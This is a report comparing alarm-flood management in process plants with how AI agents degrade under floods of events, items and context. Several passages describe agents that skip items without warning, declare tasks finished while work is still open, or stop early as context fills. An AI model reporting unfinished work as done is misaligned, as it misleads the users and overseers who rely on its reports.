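# How autonomous AI agents fail when flooded with inputs, and what alarm engineering offers

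## What a flood of inputs is, for a plant operator and for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, running them through software tools and reading the results. People now leave agents running for hours to answer email, monitor servers or write code, and an agent can receive more text than it handles well. It may then overlook an important message, repeat a step that has already failed, or report the job as finished when it isn't. Human operators in refineries, chemical plants and power stations have faced a similar problem for decades. The engineers who run those plants address it through alarm management, the discipline of deciding which signals should reach the operator and keeping them from arriving all at once.

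### How text reaches an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most agents work in much the same way. The cycle starts with a prompt, which is everything the model will read: standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then either writes a final message to the user, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. For a tool call, ordinary software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model, which chooses its next action. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

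Engineers call that ordinary software the harness. The model only turns text into more text, while the harness runs the tools, delivers messages from outside and controls what stays in the model's input. The text the model can read at one step is its context, which is measured in tokens (pieces of words). Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens for what it reads and writes combined. Each round adds a tool output and removes nothing, so the context grows until the harness intervenes. In Codex, the harness does this through compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter substitute once the token count passes a threshold. The agent then continues from the substitute.

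Some of the text in an agent's context is tool output that the agent requested, for example by searching a mailbox or opening a log. Other text arrives as events the agent did not request, such as an email, an alert from a monitoring system or a message from another agent. Anthropic's *Push events into a running session with channels*, a documentation page for the coding agent Claude Code, explains how to push chat messages, test results and monitoring alerts into an open session. It contrasts this with an ordinary tool server, which the agent queries during a task and from which "nothing is pushed".

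An agent can reduce the load from tool outputs somewhat by asking narrower questions, although it often can't tell how long an answer will be until the answer is already in the context. Only the harness, or the person who configures it, can hold back events. *ARE* (2025), a platform from Meta for testing agents in simulated surroundings such as a smartphone full of apps, does this with a simple notification policy that lists the types of event that may reach the agent. At the lowest setting, only the user's messages get through. The middle setting adds emails, other messages and calendar events, and the highest lets everything through. Permitted events wait in a queue, and the harness inserts them into the context at the start of the agent's next step. The agent can still find an email that the policy holds back by checking the inbox.

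### Arrival rate, item count and accumulated volume

"Too much input" may refer to any of three quantities, and an agent can have a lot of one and hardly any of the others.

Arrival rate is the number of events per minute. Suppose an agent handles alerts for an online shop and needs thirty seconds for each, so it can handle two a minute. The payment system fails, alerts start arriving at eight a minute, and the queue grows by six a minute. The agent falls behind even though no single alert is hard. After ten minutes sixty alerts are waiting, and the agent would need another half hour to clear them even if no more arrived. Many tests of agents can't reveal this failure because the simulated world stops while the agent works. *ARE*, a paper from Meta, makes this criticism of two well-known benchmarks, SWE-bench and τ-bench. In the paper's own simulation, the clock keeps running while the agent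 works, so slowness counts against the agent.

Item count is the number of separate things that each need a judgement. Suppose an agent opens a mailbox once, finds 300 two-line emails and has to pick out the ones that need an answer that day. No more emails are arriving, and these 300 take up little of a modern context window, but the agent may still misjudge some that it would have judged correctly one at a time. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave sixteen language models batches of 2 to 2,000 easy items, such as film reviews to sort into positive and negative, and asked for a total. Every model had judged all the items correctly in isolation. Success rates fell gradually at first, then collapsed to below 20% for every model at 2,000 items. The number of items had a stronger effect than the length of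 the text.

Their scoring, though, counted an answer as correct only if the total was exactly right, so one mistake could make the whole batch count as wrong. A model that judged each item correctly 99.9% of the time, with no errors cancelling out, would get all 2,000 right only about one time in seven. The collapse in fully correct batches is real, but someone sorting email may care more about how many individual messages the agent gets wrong.

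Accumulated volume is the number of tokens already in the context. Suppose a coding agent is working on a single bug and receives no new messages, but every test run prints 10,000 tokens of log. After forty runs, the context holds 400,000 tokens of log, nearly all of it useless, along with the one instruction the agent is supposed to follow.

These loads also turn into one another, so a fix for one can easily make another worse. If a harness holds events back until the agent finishes its current step, the sixty waiting alerts from the online shop enter the context together, and a problem of arrival rate becomes one of item count. The alerts then add to the volume at every later step until the harness removes them.

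The plainest result of overload is a missed event, one that needed a response and got no correct response in time. Three other failures come up often enough to need names:

- Looping is repeating actions or reasoning without making progress.
- Disengagement is stopping work, declaring it finished or ceasing to respond while the task is still open. Anthropic saw a mild form in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up early as its context filled.
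- Off-task drift is gradually pursuing something other than the assigned task.

None of these is proof of overload by itself. An agent can loop on a short task with an almost empty context.

### Alarms and alarm floods in a control room

In a process plant, automatic controllers make most of the minute-to-minute adjustments to valves and heaters that keep temperatures, pressures and levels near their targets. A separate safety system shuts equipment down if a measurement reaches a dangerous limit. The operator handles problems the controllers don't correct. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes the job as interpreting the alarms, working out the likely cause, considering possible interventions and acting before the process reaches a protective shutdown. Each operator has a control-room console for one area of the plant, where alarms appear on a screen or a panel of lights, often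 with a sound.

Alarm engineers use the word "alarm" more narrowly than most people do. In *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, Dunn and Sands, who co-chaired the committee for the American standard, give its definition of an alarm as a visible or audible signal of "an equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a response". If there is nothing for the operator to do, the signal isn't an alarm. A condition that the operator should merely know about is an alert, and it belongs on a different list. As Dunn and Sands write, "If there was no operator, there would be no alarms." An alarm must also leave time for the response. A high-level alarm on a tank is useful only if it sounds early enough for someone to lower the level before the safety system trips.

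Much of what reaches an agent watching an inbox would fail this test. Newsletters, notices that a routine job has succeeded and threads on which the user is only copied are all events, but few call for action. Plants apply the test to each alarm in a review called rationalization.

Even a plant whose alarms all pass the test can produce many at once, because one fault shows up in several measurements. According to Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips*, when a pump stops unexpectedly, the operator may get one alarm for the pump, another for low flow and another for low pressure at its outlet. If the control system then shuts down other equipment, that sets off more alarms.

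An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them. Chemical Engineering gives the usual rule for counting floods. A flood starts with a ten-minute interval that contains more than ten new alarms (ten or more in some versions) and continues until an interval with fewer than five. If a console receives 3, 14, 9, 6 and 4 new alarms in successive intervals, the flood begins with the 14 and ends when the 4 comes in, so it lasts half an hour. It includes the 9 and the 6, although neither would have started a flood. With a single threshold, a rate hovering around ten would be counted as several short floods. The count includes only new alarms that reach the operator in question.

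For an agent, as for an operator, a flood begins when inputs arrive faster than they can be handled, but the threshold of ten alarms doesn't carry over. Accepted alarm rates are based on what a person can sustain over a shift, as Dunn and Sands explain, and a model can read ten short alerts in seconds. The threshold for a particular agent has to come from measuring that agent.

Accumulated volume fits the comparison with a plant less well. The closest equivalent is probably the stale alarm, which has stayed active for more than 24 hours and clutters the operator's list. But a model processes its entire context at every step, while an operator doesn't reread the whole shift's alarms before each action.

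### The guideline and the two standards

Three documents dominate alarm engineering. The oldest, EEMUA 191, is a guideline from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a European body for companies that own or run industrial sites. It first came out in 1999, according to PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024), and the fourth and current edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The American standard, ISA-18.2, dates from 2009, and its current edition is the International Society of Automation's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). The International Electrotechnical Commission first published the international standard, IEC 62682, in 2014. The second and current edition, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), makes minor technical changes that follow the 2016 revision of ISA-18.2.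 EEMUA 191 has adopted the terminology of the two standards.

Both standards organize the work as a lifecycle. The plant first writes an alarm philosophy, which records what counts as an alarm, how priorities are set and who is responsible for what. Identification collects the candidate alarms, rationalization reviews them, and detailed design determines what triggers each one and how it appears on the screen. Implementation brings the alarms into service, with testing and training, and operation and maintenance follow. Monitoring and assessment tracks the alarm system's performance, management of change controls later alterations, and periodic audits check the whole process. A plant that already has alarms can start at a later stage, and ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, names monitoring and assessment, and audit, as other starting points. Similarly, anyone whose agent is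 already running would sensibly start by measuring what it receives and what it misses.

Applying alarm engineering to AI agents is still largely a proposal. EEMUA described an earlier edition of its guide as mostly generic and usable in other sectors "with appropriate interpretation", but it wrote the guide for alarm systems that serve people. Vyas and Mercangöz came closer to a direct trial by having language-model agents operate a simulated chemical plant with 22 alarms, built on the basic concepts of ISA-18.2. With no agent, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With three of the four models, and a check on each proposed action, the number fell to between 5 and 8. This is decent evidence that an agent can act usefully on alarms, but it doesn't show how an agent would handle a flood, because the simulation paused while the agent decided and alarms could not pile up. Researchers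 have tested only some of the other steps on agents or something close to them, so each step below comes with its own evidence.

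## What alarm floods do to human operators

### The explosion at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. About five hours later, one of those units released a cloud of flammable vapour that exploded. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated and published its report in 1997.

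HSE's short summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, traces the accident to a control valve at the outlet of a process vessel. The valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbon into the vessel. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, a tall burner for unwanted gas. The flare system couldn't carry that much liquid. A pipe at the outlet of its collecting drum broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon, which drifted some 110 metres before it ignited. Twenty-six people had minor injuries, and the damage came to £48 million.

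In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the two operators on duty received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. If they had split the work evenly, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm. *Improved Process Performance Using "Best Practices" in Alarm Management* (Hewitt and Andow, 2009) quotes the investigators' conclusion that "warnings of the developing problem were lost in the plethora of instrument alarms". Many of those alarms were unnecessary, and they came faster and faster. The operators missed that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving it by the normal route. This was hard to see on their screens because none gave an overview of the process.

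The flood was one cause among several. HSE also criticized poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when the operators should have shut it down. The 275 alarms came in the last eleven minutes, so they can't explain why nobody found the closed valve in the hours before that. Even an operator with time to read them all would still have had a screen showing the valve open.

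In recommendations reproduced in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, HSE said that operators should be able to tell safety-critical alarms from the rest, and that a plant should have no more alarms than an operator can effectively monitor. The ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator responding to an alarm from the control system. HSE also recommended displays that summarize the state of the whole process, including, where appropriate, how much material is going in and coming out. At Milford Haven, such a display would have shown the imbalance whatever the valve indicator showed.

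Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had faced a similar combination fifteen years earlier. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor, while a light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the control room had no way to suppress unimportant ones, and that the printer logging the alarms fell more than two hours behind. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. According to the trade magazine Control Global, the number of alarms at nuclear plants had risen from 300 in 1968 to 1,200 in 1978.

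Both control rooms had a false valve indication as well as a flood, so neither accident shows what a flood does by itself. But both show that an alarm system can make an operator's job harder when the operator most needs its help.

### How often real plants have floods

Bransby and Jenkinson surveyed alarm management in chemical plants and power stations for HSE and reported the results in *Alarming performance* (1998). According to Human Factors 101's summary, the survey found that the problems at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery were widespread in industry and preventable. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, by David Strobhar and Craig Harvey in Chemical Processing, cites an average of five alarms per ten minutes from an HSE study, apparently the same one. EEMUA's guideline classes that rate as probably too demanding for normal operation.

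The most detailed comparison of plants with the guideline comes from the Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, a group of companies led by the control-system maker Honeywell. Some experienced engineers had said that EEMUA's two best-known targets were unrealistic. These were an average of less than one alarm per ten minutes and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset. To test this claim, the consortium collected 90 months of data from 37 consoles at its members' sites, or about two and a half months per console. Andow (2005) counts 40 consoles in an earlier presentation of the benchmark, *Alarm Management and Operator Graphics*. One operator normally ran each console.

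The engineers were half right. Hewitt and Andow report that sites could reach and sustain average rates that EEMUA considers manageable or better. Chemical Processing reports a mean of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation and a median of 1.77. At least half of the measured rates therefore missed the target of less than one, but at least half were within the two per ten minutes that EEMUA considers manageable.

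But every console had at least one flood of ten or more alarms in ten minutes during the period, and 60% had at least one ten-minute interval with more than 100. The consoles belonged to companies that had joined a consortium on abnormal situations, so the average plant of the time was probably worse. The measure is harsh, though, since a single bad interval in two and a half months was enough to fail a console. The share of time each console spent in flood would be more useful to a plant manager, but Hewitt and Andow show it only on a chart, without percentages.

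More surprisingly, a console's peak alarm rate had little to do with how thoroughly the plant had rationalized its alarms. Hewitt and Andow credit EEMUA's guidance with most of the recent improvement in normal alarm rates, but they call floods the most difficult problem and ask for more work on them. A likely explanation is that engineers rationalize alarms one at a time, while a flood can consist of alarms that are each justified. Even after rationalization, a pump that stops will set off alarms for both low flow and low pressure.

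An acceptable average alarm rate can hide floods. *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (VanCamp, 2016) gives a typical monthly report with an average of 16.5 alarms an hour, somewhat over the recommended 12 but below the level at which the plant would have to act. During floods the rate was 100.7 an hour, more than the operator could handle, and outside them it was 7.9. These figures imply that the console was in flood about 9% of the time and that more than half of the month's alarms arrived during floods.

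### Experiments that varied the alarm rate

Plant records count alarms but seldom show how well the operator dealt with each one. The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of oil and chemical companies and control-system vendors, paid Louisiana State University to test this on a simulated pipeline. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010) describes the first experiment, which Harvey supervised.

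The participants were 39 student volunteers who had trained on the simulator. Each worked through ten scenarios, two each at rates of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 alarms in ten minutes. One scenario in each pair showed the alarms in a chronological list, and the other showed them grouped by priority. Uhack measured how long the students took to acknowledge an alarm and to start correcting the problem, and whether their response was right.

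Performance was almost identical from one alarm to ten, then dropped sharply at 20. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010) reports that at the highest rate the students did about 40% better with the grouped list than with the chronological one. They also left more time for urgent alarms by spending less on minor ones. The journal version of the work, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2015), recommends a maximum of one alarm a minute. That limit is cautious, because the study tested nothing between 10 and 20 and the students' real limit might have been anywhere from 11 to 19.

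This experiment tested students rather than operators, in sessions of only ten minutes, and a third of the alarms were high priority, far more than a well-run plant would have. A second experiment, reported in Buddaraju's *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011), addressed some of these limitations. It tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in hour-long sessions, at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. Its alarms were 5% high priority, 15% medium and 80% low, the mix that EEMUA and ISA suggest.

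The operators' response time changed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. The figures in Chemical Processing show why the change came there. At 15 alarms per ten minutes, an alarm arrived every 40 seconds and took about 19 seconds to handle, so the operator was busy roughly half the time. At 30, an alarm arrived every 20 seconds and took almost 26 seconds to handle. An operator could finish only about 23 of every 30 alarms, and the backlog would grow by about 40 alarms an hour. In practice, the operators kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms and let the low-priority ones wait.

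If each alarm had still taken 19 seconds, the operators could just about have handled 30 alarms. They fell behind because each alarm took longer as alarms became more frequent, which Strobhar and Harvey attribute to the extra time needed to assess new ones. When work slows down as it accumulates, people go from keeping up to falling behind fairly abruptly. This may be why both experiments found little or no harm over a range of alarm rates and then a sudden drop in performance.

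The grouped list helped the working operators less than it had helped the students. The operators' average response times were better with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even so, 80% of them preferred it. Strobhar and Harvey suggest that grouping helps only when there are many urgent alarms. An operator facing 30 alarms per ten minutes, 5% of them high priority, saw one or two urgent ones, while a student facing 20, a third of them high priority, saw six or seven. A later Louisiana State experiment gives grouping more support. In *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response*, Datta (2014) had 31 people use one of three displays, at 10 or 20 alarms per ten minutes. Those using a revised version of the grouped list responded fastest and most accurately.

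Experience made a difference only at the higher alarm rate. When working operators repeated part of the students' experiment, the two groups performed about equally at ten alarms in ten minutes, but the operators were about twice as fast at 20.

An older British experiment found a far higher limit for a much simpler job. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues asked 45 people who weren't operators to watch a scrolling list of messages and click a button to classify each as one of four target alarms or as something else. In spare moments, they also judged whether pairs of rotated shapes matched. Messages arrived every one, four or eight seconds. People detected the targets less well at one message a second, but did no worse at one every four seconds than at one every eight. The proportion of messages that were targets (2%, 6% or 10%) made no significant difference.

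One message every four seconds is 150 in ten minutes, five times the rate at which Buddaraju's operators fell behind. The obvious difference is that Stanton's participants only had to recognize a message, while an operator has to find out what has gone wrong and correct it. So a limit on alarms means little without a description of what each alarm requires. Such differences in the work may also be why the studies that Control Global mentions put a typical operator's limit between 1 and 15 alarms a minute. The experiment by Stanton and colleagues had only five people in each of nine groups and could easily have missed a moderate effect, so its null results deserve some caution.

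By any of the pipeline results, the alarm load at Milford Haven was unmanageable. Two operators faced 275 alarms in 10.7 minutes, or nearly 130 each per ten minutes if split evenly. That is more than four times the rate at which experienced people fell behind even when they had no other tasks.

### Where ten alarms in ten minutes comes from

The ten-alarm limit is older than these experiments. EEMUA published its rates in 1999, and Strobhar told Automation World that they rested generally on consensus estimates. ISA-18.2, the American standard of 2009, used essentially the same numbers. VanCamp, who works for the control-system vendor Emerson and is a voting member of the ISA-18.2 committee, similarly writes that the targets rest in large part on the practical experience of the companies on the committees, and that validating them will take more research on operators. The agreement between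 the guideline and the standards is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, because the later documents built on the first one.

Chemical Processing reports the levels that EEMUA and ISA recommend, and VanCamp lists the limits that plants typically use in their monthly reports.

| What the plant counts | Recommended level | Support from studies of operators |
|---|---|---|
| New alarms per operator per ten minutes, on average, in steady operation | EEMUA: less than 1 is the goal, 2 is manageable, 5 is probably too demanding. ISA-18.2: 1 to 2 | Weak. Students had no trouble with 5 or 10, but only for ten minutes and with no other duties |
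| New alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset | EEMUA: fewer than 10 is manageable, more than 20 is hard to cope with | Fair. Students slowed down somewhere between 10 and 20, and working operators fell behind at 30 |
| Share of ten-minute periods with more than 10 new alarms | VanCamp: target below 1%, action above 5% | None. The experiments didn't test how often an operator can face a flood |

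The students' results fit EEMUA's guideline rather well when compared with its figures for the period just after an upset. The students coped with ten alarms in ten minutes, and for that period EEMUA puts the boundary between manageable and hard to cope with at 10 to 20 alarms. Strobhar argued in 2010 that the results seem to contradict EEMUA, which rates ten alarms in ten minutes "very likely to be unacceptable". But that rating applies to a long-term average, and the students' ten-minute session is much closer to the period just after an upset.

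The target for steady operation is harder to judge because it has to leave operators time to monitor and adjust the process, talk to colleagues in the plant and keep records. The pipeline experiments left out all that work, so, as Strobhar and Harvey point out, they give an upper limit for alarm handling alone. Strobhar and Harvey describe the EEMUA and ISA numbers as conservative and think experienced operators could probably handle more. That may be true for an hour, but nobody in these experiments worked a twelve-hour shift with five alarms every ten minutes, so the experiments don't show whether that rate is too high.

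A console can meet the 1% target and still spend more than seven hours a month in ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms. A 30-day month contains 4,320 such periods, and the target allows 43 of them to exceed ten alarms. Those seven hours are likely to include any serious upsets the plant had that month.

All these limits also rest on the assumption that operators perform better with fewer alarms, and the evidence for that is mixed. Stanton and colleagues review a 1989 study by Sanquist and Fujita in which an advanced display removed 80% of the alarms and coded the rest by colour. Operators using it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control than operators with the conventional display. A 1985 study by Baker and colleagues also failed to show better performance with a system that removed alarms by logical rules. Stanton and colleagues think the deleted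 alarms, though redundant, had helped operators follow the process, and that operators without them had to search for the information. Sanquist and Fujita suggested that the extra actions might instead reflect better diagnosis. Because the advanced display changed both the colours and the number of alarms, the study can't show which change caused the result. Still, the number of alarms a filter removes is a poor measure of whether it works.

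### What operators do during a flood

Triage is the behaviour with the best evidence. Both pipeline experiments timed people's responses and found that, under heavy load, they kept up their speed on urgent alarms by neglecting minor ones. This is sensible as long as the priorities are right. But if most alarms in a plant are assigned high priority, as in one of VanCamp's examples, the operator cannot use priority to choose among them.

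Skilled operators may also use only a few of the alarms they see. Stanton and colleagues cite an earlier review's account of a 1972 study by Duncan in which seven alarms came up at once. The skilled operator apparently never used more than four, and often used only one, relying on rules of thumb about likely causes and then checking selected readings. Seven alarms are too few to be a flood, but the finding suggests that experts don't work through even a short list from top to bottom.

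An operator can acknowledge an alarm without understanding it. The operator presses a button that usually silences the sound and marks the alarm as seen. Zwaga and Veldkamp noted in 1984 that when alarms keep switching on and off, operators tend to acknowledge them before finding out where they are. On some panels the light then changes from flashing to steady, so the new alarm looks the same as all the others. An operator who has read very little can therefore leave a log full of prompt acknowledgements. Sorkin wrote in 1989 that people regularly went further and disabled warning systems in locomotives, aircraft and process plants, and suggested high alarm rates, false alarms and unpleasant sounds as reasons.

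Operators' distrust of alarms is partly observed and partly inferred. Kragt and Bonten found in 1983 that only 7% of alarms led an operator to do anything. If the operators were right to leave the others alone, assuming that the next alarm needed no action would have been correct 93% of the time. Hale and Glendon proposed in 1987 that after repeated false alarms, operators initially assume the next one is false too. This is plausible and fits the 7% figure, but counting actions doesn't show what operators believed. Some may have read each alarm carefully and correctly decided that it could wait.

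The evidence is thinnest for fixation, in which an operator concentrates on one problem and overlooks alarms about another. Chemical Engineering Progress (2017) calls this attention tunnelling and lists it among the human causes of failed alarm response. The operators at Milford Haven, who kept trying to run a unit they should have shut down, look like an example, but they may equally have been under pressure to keep producing or have believed the valve indicator. After an explosion, investigators know which alarm mattered, so almost anything else the operators did will look like fixation.

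Some of the difficulty may lie in the operators' displays. Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries through alarm summary display*, write that the summary displays meant for managing floods don't fully support operators during plant upsets. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes a test of alternative displays in simulated floods. Before the test, the operators learned to use a summary to see which area of the plant needed attention and then select only that area's alarms, a strategy that also works with an ordinary alarm list. The floods averaged 110 alarms per ten minutes, but only about 30 of those were different alarms and the rest were repeats.

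## How agent accuracy falls as events and noise increase

The pipeline experiments changed the alarm rate and little else. The best-controlled experiments on language models vary the number of items, but they test a model that answers a single prompt, with no tools and no time pressure. Tests of working agents are more realistic, but most change several variables at once.

### Many items in one prompt

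Chen and colleagues gave sixteen models batches of up to 2,000 easy items. The eight tasks included counting the odd numbers in a list, counting the people named in a set of sentences and adding up the answers to small arithmetic problems. To exclude hard items, they first gave every model the items one at a time, 2,500 for most tasks, and kept only those that all the models got right. They also dropped three tasks and two models with too many mistakes on single items. When a model failed on a batch, the cause was therefore the batch rather than an item the model couldn't handle by itself.

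With fewer than 50 items, the models' average success rate was above 60% on every task except arithmetic. Success fell noticeably above 200 items, and at 1,000 or more every model got less than 40% of its totals right. Averaged over all tasks and batch sizes, GPT-5 succeeded 82% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 80%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 60% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 38%.

A small, constant error rate produces much the same slow decline and collapse as a model reaching its limit. The model imagined earlier, which judges 99.9% of items correctly, would get every item right in 95% of batches of 50, 82% of batches of 200 and 37% of batches of 1,000.

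Individual judgements, which Chen and colleagues collected from twelve of the cheaper models, show that the cause differs by model. When Grok 4 Fast misjudged anything in a batch, it misjudged 117 items on average. A constant error rate of 0.1% would produce about two mistakes even in the largest batch, so this model's judgement did deteriorate. Gemini 2.5 Flash misjudged items in only 13% of runs, and in those runs it misjudged only five or six. Yet it had failed 62% of the runs that asked only for a total. Much of its trouble was apparently in adding up or formatting the answer, which matters less to someone who wants each email sorted correctly.

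Malformed answers, which the scoring software couldn't read, became much more common above 200 items and reached nearly 30% at 2,000. Chen and colleagues capped each answer at 20,000 tokens, which probably caused at least some of these failures. A follow-up, *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (October 2026), includes results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer open model, with different caps. With a 20,000-token cap, 34% of its answers were invalid, compared with 1% at 100,000 tokens. The figures imply that its overall success rate rose from about 50% to 73%. The model also worked explicitly through every item in 117 of 270 runs with the larger cap, compared with 18 with the smaller one. A model may skip items or break off halfway if its cap is too low, and whoever configures an agent can often raise the cap.

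The models rarely gave any warning. They left some items out in 171 of 4,620 runs, nearly all with 500 items or more, and suggested working in smaller batches in only 27 of those 171. An agent that handled an inbox this way would skip emails and report the job done.

Chen and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of item count from that of text length. They padded each item with a few irrelevant sentences about grass and sky, which raised the average item length from 136 to 326 tokens but barely changed success rates. Across their other runs, success fell as item count and length rose, but it correlated more strongly with item count (rank correlation of -0.61) than with length (-0.37). Among batches with the same number of items, length made no detectable difference. These results are good evidence that item count matters independently of length, but weaker evidence that length doesn't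 matter, because repeated sentences are easy to ignore and the experiment didn't include extremely long prompts.

For agents, the closest match to this experiment is the case described earlier in this report, where a harness holds back sixty alerts and then inserts them all into the context together. The agent has to judge many items in one reading, as the models in the experiment did. But unlike those models, an agent can also write a short program to do the counting, or open the emails one by one. Chen and colleagues didn't test such workarounds, so their results describe what happens when an agent doesn't use them.

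They also asked only for exact totals, and results for other kinds of question are more mixed. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026) tests models on collections of social media posts. Every type of model gave worse numerical answers beyond 500 posts. On yes-or-no questions, though, closed models and large open ones declined only slightly as the collections grew, while smaller open models collapsed. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models also become less accurate at picking one item out of many as the number of options rises, up to 640, across several tasks and model families. The decline appeared even in a strong closed model. Prompting Llama-3.1-8B to reason step by step or criticize its own answer didn't prevent it, but that is a small, old model.

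*When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) is closer to the agent setting because it tested models on records of what agents had done. When a model with the whole record in its context had to count how often something had happened, its accuracy fell from 100% to 80% as the average number of events rose from 14 to 53, which is still not many for an agent that runs all day. The comparison used only 20 records, so the exact figures could easily shift.

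### Events that arrive while the agent works

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps. It runs on Meta's ARE platform, whose clock keeps running while the agent works. In one scenario, the agent has to message the user's colleagues to ask who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. An automatic checker compares every action that changes something, such as a sent message or a booked ride, with a correct solution written by a person.

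On the scenarios with deadlines, GPT-5 did worse the more it reasoned. It solved 5.2% of them with minimal reasoning, 2.3% with low and none with high, although high reasoning gave it the best score of any model on most other kinds of scenario. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time spent generating text, GPT-5 with high reasoning solved 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. So these models could often solve the scenarios but acted too late. Allowing several tool calls at once raised or lowered scores on these scenarios by at most 1.5 percentage points.

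These scenarios contain few events, so little backlog builds up. But the longer an agent takes per event, the lower the arrival rate it can keep up with, so extra reasoning that improves each decision also lengthens the queue. The pipeline operators similarly fell behind because each alarm took longer to handle.

Gaia2 has a separate set of 160 scenarios with two kinds of noise. Irrelevant events such as spam arrive at random, ten a minute by default. Tools also have a 10% chance of failure by default, and some of their names or inputs change. Of the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, GPT-5 with high reasoning did best, solving 35.4% of the noisy scenarios. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 27.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 20.4% and GPT-4o 4.6%. Across the five ordinary categories, GPT-5 averaged 48% and Claude 4 Sonnet 38%, but comparing the noisy scores with these averages overstates the effect of noise.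 The noisy scenarios are altered copies of a subset that seems to be harder than the rest, since Claude 4 Sonnet solved only 31.2% of it without noise.

Froger and colleagues varied the amount of noise for only one model, Claude 4 Sonnet. It solved 31.2% of the scenarios with no noise, 35.0% with low noise, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% with high noise. Those percentages match 50, 56, 38 and 13 successes out of 160. With samples of this size, chance could explain the gap between no noise and the default level, but not the fall to 8.1%.

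The experiment raised the rates of tool failures and events together, so it can't show how much of that fall came from events. Given the results on tool noise below, I suspect broken tools did more harm than events, but a run with events alone would settle it. The event rate is also hard to interpret. Ten events a minute is ten times the rate at which a plant would declare an alarm flood, but none of these events needs a response, and some, such as new product listings, never enter the agent's context at the default notification setting. The noise therefore tests whether an agent can ignore distractions, not whether it can keep up with events that matter.

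*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou et al., 2026) tests newer models on events that do matter. In its 200 tasks, a main agent delegates parts of the work to about three subagents and continues working while they report back. A report can change what the main agent should do. In one task, the agent has saved an agreement to buy something for $42 when an older offer arrives late, and it should keep the agreement unchanged. In another, a message announcing finished work arrives twice, and the agent should not act on it again.

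Half of the score for each response comes from the final result and half from the agent's process. The process score covers whether the agent made the necessary changes, kept work that was still valid, avoided forbidden changes and checked the result, excluding any criteria that don't apply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra made the right changes to a research proposal and kept its original goals but never checked the revision. It got two thirds of the marks for process and full marks for the result, for a total of 83 out of 100.

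Most responses were much worse than that. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average of the nine agents, at 45.1, and Gemini 3 Flash the lowest, at 19.2. Recovery programs that Zeng and colleagues wrote for the same events scored above 96, so the tasks were possible. Averaged over the agents, the score was 8.6 when a report was a duplicate and 12.2 when a subagent had failed. The low score for duplicates is worrying because about 80 of every 110 alarms in the simulated plant floods described earlier were repeats. But it may overstate how badly agents handle repeats, because runs in which the main agent finished before the duplicate arrived counted as zero, and each kind of event had its own set of tasks.

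All nine agents completed fewer tasks when reports arrived one at a time than when the harness held them and delivered them together. On average they completed 26.0% of tasks instead of 29.7%, with losses ranging from 1 to 6 percentage points. Some of the drop came from agents that declared the task finished while a subagent was still working, which can't happen if the harness waits for every subagent. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plan after every report improved their response scores by only about three points.

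These results do not show that a harness should always deliver events in batches. The batches held only about three reports, and the counting experiments found problems with large ones. Urgent alerts also should not wait for a batch. Because the harness inserted at most one new report into each request to the main agent, these tasks measure the harm from an interruption, which is probably less than the harm from a flood.

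Interruptions may be a problem partly because an event that arrives while an agent is thinking usually has to wait for the next step. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs several overlapping streams of thought in one model, so it can take in new input while working on something else. The paper demonstrates this with Qwen 3.x models on video, games and monitoring, without extra training.

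### Noisy instructions and tool outputs

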